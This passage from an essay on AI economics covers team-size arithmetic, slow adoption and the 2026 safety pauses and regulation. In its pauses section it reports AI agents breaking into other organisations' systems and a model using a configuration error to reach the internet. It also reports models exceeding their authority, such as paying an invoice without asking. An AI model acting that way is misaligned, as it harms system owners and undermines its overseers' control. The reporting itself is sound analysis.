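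Some simple arithmetic, much cruder than the model in their working paper, shows why coordination limits the size of a team. Let each agent produce one unit of work, and let every pair of agents lose 0.15 units through misunderstandings and duplicated effort. A team of n agents then produces

n − 0.15 × n(n − 1)/2

which is highest at seven agents, with 3.85 units. An eighth agent reduces the total, because it adds seven new pairs. If each agent became twice as productive and the losses doubled too, output would double but the best team would still have seven members. Halving the loss per pair instead would raise the best size to 14 and nearly double output. With no losses at all, the team could grow without limit.

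In the working paper's model, an all-AI company also works best with about seven copies, according to 新智元's *0裁员，专家工资先降30%！DeepMind联创推演AI第一刀* (2026). Human companies have similar limits because managers can attend to only so much, information gets lost between departments, and people look after their own careers. AI agents might eventually avoid most of these problems, and then a single AI company could grow large enough to take over a whole market.

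Before that point, the model allows for what Imas and colleagues call minimal AGI, a system that at least matches the average person at every task. Companies stay the same size and hardly anyone loses a job, because teams of people with complementary skills still do better. Pay for the skills that AI has matched falls towards the cost of computing. Imas therefore expects AI to affect wages before employment. If this is right, stable employment figures are weak evidence that AI isn't good enough.

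This is a theoretical model from a company that sells AI, and its 108 pages contain no forecast. Some evidence supports its emphasis on coordination. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam reviews experiments with parallel agents and finds that adding agents helps to solve many problems faster, but that the benefit falls off very quickly on harder problems. He acknowledges that there isn't much data. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, seems to point the other way, since many people attribute the solution to a large swarm of agents. But one success doesn't show how much a smaller group would have achieved.

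Employers also pay people to coordinate with others. An accountant has to ask a colleague about a missing receipt, explain a problem to her manager and leave notes that her replacement can follow. A system that solves every isolated accounting problem but can't do these things isn't yet doing substantially all of her work. So poor coordination is better described as a missing ability than as a reason why human-level systems earn so little.

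### Slow adoption or inadequate systems?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known case for slow adoption in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that AI methods improve faster than developers can turn them into products, and that people and organisations change how they work more slowly still. They expect this last stage to take decades, as it did with electricity, especially where mistakes are dangerous. On this view, income would lag far behind ability even if developers stopped improving their models.

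The comparison with electricity works well for tools but badly for a system that could substitute for a worker. An electric motor couldn't learn a job, but a human-level system could read the same emails as a new employee, use the same software and ask the same questions, so a firm wouldn't have to redesign anything before using it. American employers hire about five million people in a normal month. If AI filled one in ten of those jobs at $20,000 a year each, developers would be earning an extra $120 billion a year after twelve months, without any firm having to dismiss anyone or rebuild a department. That is more than Anthropic and OpenAI now earn from everything they sell.

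Employers would have some good reasons to hesitate, such as not knowing who is responsible when an AI makes an expensive mistake. Many would wait for others to go first. It's hard to believe that nearly all would wait long when a competitor that didn't could cut its office payroll by half.

A shortage of chips could also keep income down by limiting how much work developers can sell, but a developer short of chips would raise its prices if its system were as good as an accountant. The Straits Times attributes part of OpenAI's recovery this year to "aggressive price cuts", and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that OpenAI priced its GPT-6.1 Terra model, which it aims at jobs such as invoice processing, 50% below two others in its range. Competition between developers explains some of this, but a company wouldn't normally need to discount a system that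 could replace a clerk.

OpenAI's recent sales also suggest that customers can react quickly. According to the Wall Street Journal's sources, revenue surged after the well-received launch of GPT-6 in September and then stalled, largely because GPT-6.2 disappointed users. If slow reorganisation were the main limit on spending, a single weak release shouldn't have affected revenue so soon. The evidence isn't conclusive, because some customers may have switched to a rival's model, which is much easier than reorganising an insurance company.

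Anthropic and OpenAI face as few barriers to adopting AI as any company, since they know the models better than anyone and could give them access to every file. Yet Anthropic's researchers told METR that they use the models mainly as assistants, and in October OpenAI's agents failed at about two-thirds of research tasks of four to eight hours. Slow adoption probably explains much of why existing tools haven't spread further, but the systems' limitations seem to better explain the gap between $108 billion and the trillions that human-level AI could earn.

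New companies could show more clearly over the next few years whether reorganisation is the main obstacle, because they have no old departments to reorganise. If it is, accounting and insurance firms run almost entirely by AI should soon be taking customers from established ones. Mollick's small teams are weak evidence for this, but each still includes two or three people.

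## How much delay comes from safety concerns and regulation?

Some of the delay is deliberate. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped part of their training to work on safety, and the US government held up several releases. Most of these measures lasted days or weeks, and nearly all are recent, so they can't explain why nobody has built a human-level system in the seventy years since the Dartmouth conference. They may have more effect on how soon somebody does.

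### Why developers hurry

A developer that releases an unsafe system gets the income from it but bears only part of any harm. Suppose waiting a month for extra tests would cost a developer $2 billion in profit, mostly because customers would buy from a rival. The tests would make an accident that does $300 billion of damage two percentage points less likely, so waiting would prevent $6 billion of damage on average. But if the developer expects to pay for only a tenth of the damage, waiting saves it $600 million, which is less than the profit it would lose, so it releases the system now.

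Some people in the industry think damage on this scale is possible. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misbehaving agents could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Courts can reduce the problem by making developers pay for harm they cause through carelessness, but victims have to prove the carelessness, and a company can't pay out more than it is worth.

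The developer also ignores some of the costs of waiting. Customers usually get most of the benefit of a new product, so if the month's delay cost them $10 billion, releasing early would be better for society despite the risk. Private incentives make developers move too fast only if the expected harm to other people is larger than what customers gain by having the system sooner. That is more likely for very powerful systems than for a better spreadsheet assistant.

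Competition makes it harder for AI developers to slow down. Suppose two developers would each earn $50 billion if both slowed down and $40 billion if both raced, because racing causes more accidents. If only one raced, it would earn $70 billion and the other $10 billion. Each earns more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and earn less than if both had slowed down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies this puzzle, known as the prisoner's dilemma, to the AI companies.

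More than 1,200 employees of those companies made a similar point in an open letter in July. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, according to the text in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a joint slowdown, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

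A joint slowdown would work only if each developer could check that the others had slowed, which is difficult because they train their models in private. Lawfare reports that Anthropic would expect to slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. Competition law is another obstacle, because an agreement among rivals to hold back their products can look like a scheme to restrict supply and raise prices. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) argues that fear of antitrust accusations may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation.

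OpenAI and Anthropic have each paused without their rivals doing the same, so the dilemma doesn't fully describe their situation. An accident can drive away a developer's customers and prompt regulators to act, which gives the developer some reason to be careful even if its rivals aren't.

### The pauses of 2026

Most of the pauses followed incidents in which AI agents entered computer systems without permission. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic, Meta and Google later disclosed that their models had entered other organisations' systems during tests, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

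OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to release. In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. It then had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* adds that the stop also covered OpenAI's internal use of these models.

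OpenAI also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

Anthropic suspended some of its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks in the summer. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such temporary changes were a good first step, but that the industry needed predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify.

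On 30 November, Anthropic said it had postponed the pre-training of its next model from November to January, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its security by then. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports that no incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic had used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models, although Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that it had updated its best models in recent months.

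| What the developer stopped | Kind of delay | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning of models meant for release | Training | 2 weeks, now over |
| OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models | Training and use | 11 days, over since 1 October |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra | Release | 2½ to 7 weeks, until GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Anthropic: riskier training environments | Training | Several weeks |
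| Anthropic: pre-training of its next model | Training | At least 6 weeks, until January |
| Anthropic: general release of new frontier models | Release | Still in force at the end of November |

### How much time the pauses cost

The delays of known length in the table add up to about 21 weeks, or 0.6% of the time since 1956, assuming that "several weeks" means four and that GPT-6.1 Astra would otherwise have come out on 1 October. This total overstates the loss, because the delays were split between two companies and some of them overlapped. OpenAI lost less than four weeks of training, and Anthropic lost perhaps ten.

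Earlier delays were also short. Amodei has said that Anthropic had a version of Claude in 2022, before ChatGPT, and held it back to avoid starting an arms race. According to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*, he thinks this probably gained the world "a few months". Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025) reports that Anthropic delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet for almost a week in February 2025 to test whether it could help somebody make biological weapons. For most of the decades before these delays, AI systems were too weak for anyone to have a reason to hold them back.

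Delaying a model's release slows research less than delaying its training, because the developer can use the finished model to write code and run experiments while customers wait. Researchers can also make up for part of a training delay if they keep working. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given result threefold a year, a training run that starts six weeks late can be about 13% more efficient. Anthropic will probably gain less than that, since it moved technical staff to safety and security.

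Restrictions on use delay some customers without delaying the model's release. GPT-6.2 Astra is on sale, but OpenAI rates the model's cybersecurity risk as "critical" and has tightened the filters that block dangerous requests, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). These filters may greatly limit what security testers can do with the model, while hardly affecting users such as accountants. *OpenAI a lansat GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026) reports that the company plans to give more verified security professionals access to less restricted tools.

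Continuing safety work could cause more delay than the pauses, though it attracts less attention. Suppose a developer moves a fifth of its research effort to safety work that does nothing for its models' abilities. If total effort triples every year, as it has recently, the remaining four-fifths reaches any given level later by

ln 1.25 / ln 3 ≈ 0.2 years

or about ten and a half weeks. The true cost is smaller if some of the safety work also makes the models more useful.

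A delay of a few weeks can matter a great deal to one company. Before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook GPT-6 Astra on some coding tests and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon overtook it on a general index, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). They might have done so even if OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra on time. Customers who wanted a better model in the meantime could buy one elsewhere, so OpenAI's restraint delayed its own progress more than the field's.

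### Amodei's proposals to slow down

Amodei proposed a longer and more organised slowdown in his September essay. He wanted developers to give independent evaluators nearly the same access as employees, so that outsiders could check the developers' promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian countries. He thinks even an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger. He also thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the risks from them.

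Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported the proposal, and Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. But Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown and China's Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that American restraint might slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. Restraint would not have this effect if Chinese developers could make the same advances independently.

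*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a possible law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. The law would also limit AI's role in improving itself and the overall pace of progress. Amodei still thinks that stopping AI development completely is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

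One of his ideas is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a new model to help build its successors. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait. If the new model would make research 20% faster than the old one did, the developer would lose less than three days of progress at the old pace by waiting 14 days, and 18 days by waiting 90. If the new model would double the pace, the developer would lose 14 and 90 days. A waiting period therefore slows research only a little today, but it would slow it more if AI took over most of the work.

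Critics called the plan too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, thinks nothing in it would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so official approval could make dangerous work look safe. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause advanced development until Congress passes comprehensive rules.

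Other critics think Amodei wants too much regulation. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, accused him of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026) replies that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. That is true, but regulation can still slow down a successful industry. New airliners, for example, take years to certify.

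No binding limit on the pace of AI development had followed by early December. The accord that leading companies signed with Trump in September is voluntary. Anthropic and OpenAI have both let evaluators in, but the blogger thezvi says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither gives them the full access an employee has, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI told readers of Amodei's essay to judge Anthropic by its lobbying. He says it has supported only one federal bill, which contained none of the essay's strong measures.

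### Laws that can delay a model

Export controls, which restrict foreign access to American technology, have delayed leading models. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 completely for several weeks in 2026 to comply with them, according to Fortune (2026). The government also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers, after officials found it had capabilities similar to those of Anthropic's models. These measures limited who could use finished models but didn't stop the companies from training new ones.

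Other laws in force are less likely to cause a long delay. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but they don't need the state's permission to release a model. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission can order them to restrict or withdraw a model, but they could still train it and sell it elsewhere.

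The US government has no general licensing system for AI models. Anthropic's draft federal bill would let the Commerce Department ask a court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and inadequate safeguards (thezvi, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Congress hasn't passed the bill.

### Does safety work speed up adoption?

Safety work might also bring in income from AI sooner, because firms won't delegate much to a system they can't trust. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made this argument in 2025, saying that models were more likely to "go off the rails" on complex tasks and that Anthropic was working on this so that people could delegate a lot of work at once, according to NBC New York's *Anthropic adds Claude 4 security measures to limit risk*.

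He is right about some kinds of safety work. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because the model exceeded its authority, as the office system did when it paid a $9,000 invoice without asking. A developer that fixes this problem makes its model safer and easier to sell. But the argument doesn't apply to filters that refuse cybersecurity requests, because they make the model less useful to some honest customers. Nor does it apply to protecting a model's weights from theft, which is important but doesn't help the model do an accountant's job.

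Even useful safety work may not repay the developer quickly. Suppose a model would earn $2 billion a month and its developer holds it back for six weeks, losing about $3 billion. If the safety work makes the model reliable enough to earn 20% more, the developer recovers the loss in seven and a half months. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra after less than three months. If this model were replaced as quickly, the delay would pay for itself only if later models kept the improvement or if it raised sales by much more than 20%. A larger rise is plausible when the improvement lets customers stop checking the model's output.

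GPT-6.2 Astra is a reason not to assume that a more cautious release will sell better. In an early December review, thezvi judged it intelligent but less useful than its predecessor in many ways, and OpenAI's revenue reportedly stalled after users found it disappointing. Nobody has shown that the safety work caused these problems, and OpenAI's effort to make the model cheaper to run may also have contributed.
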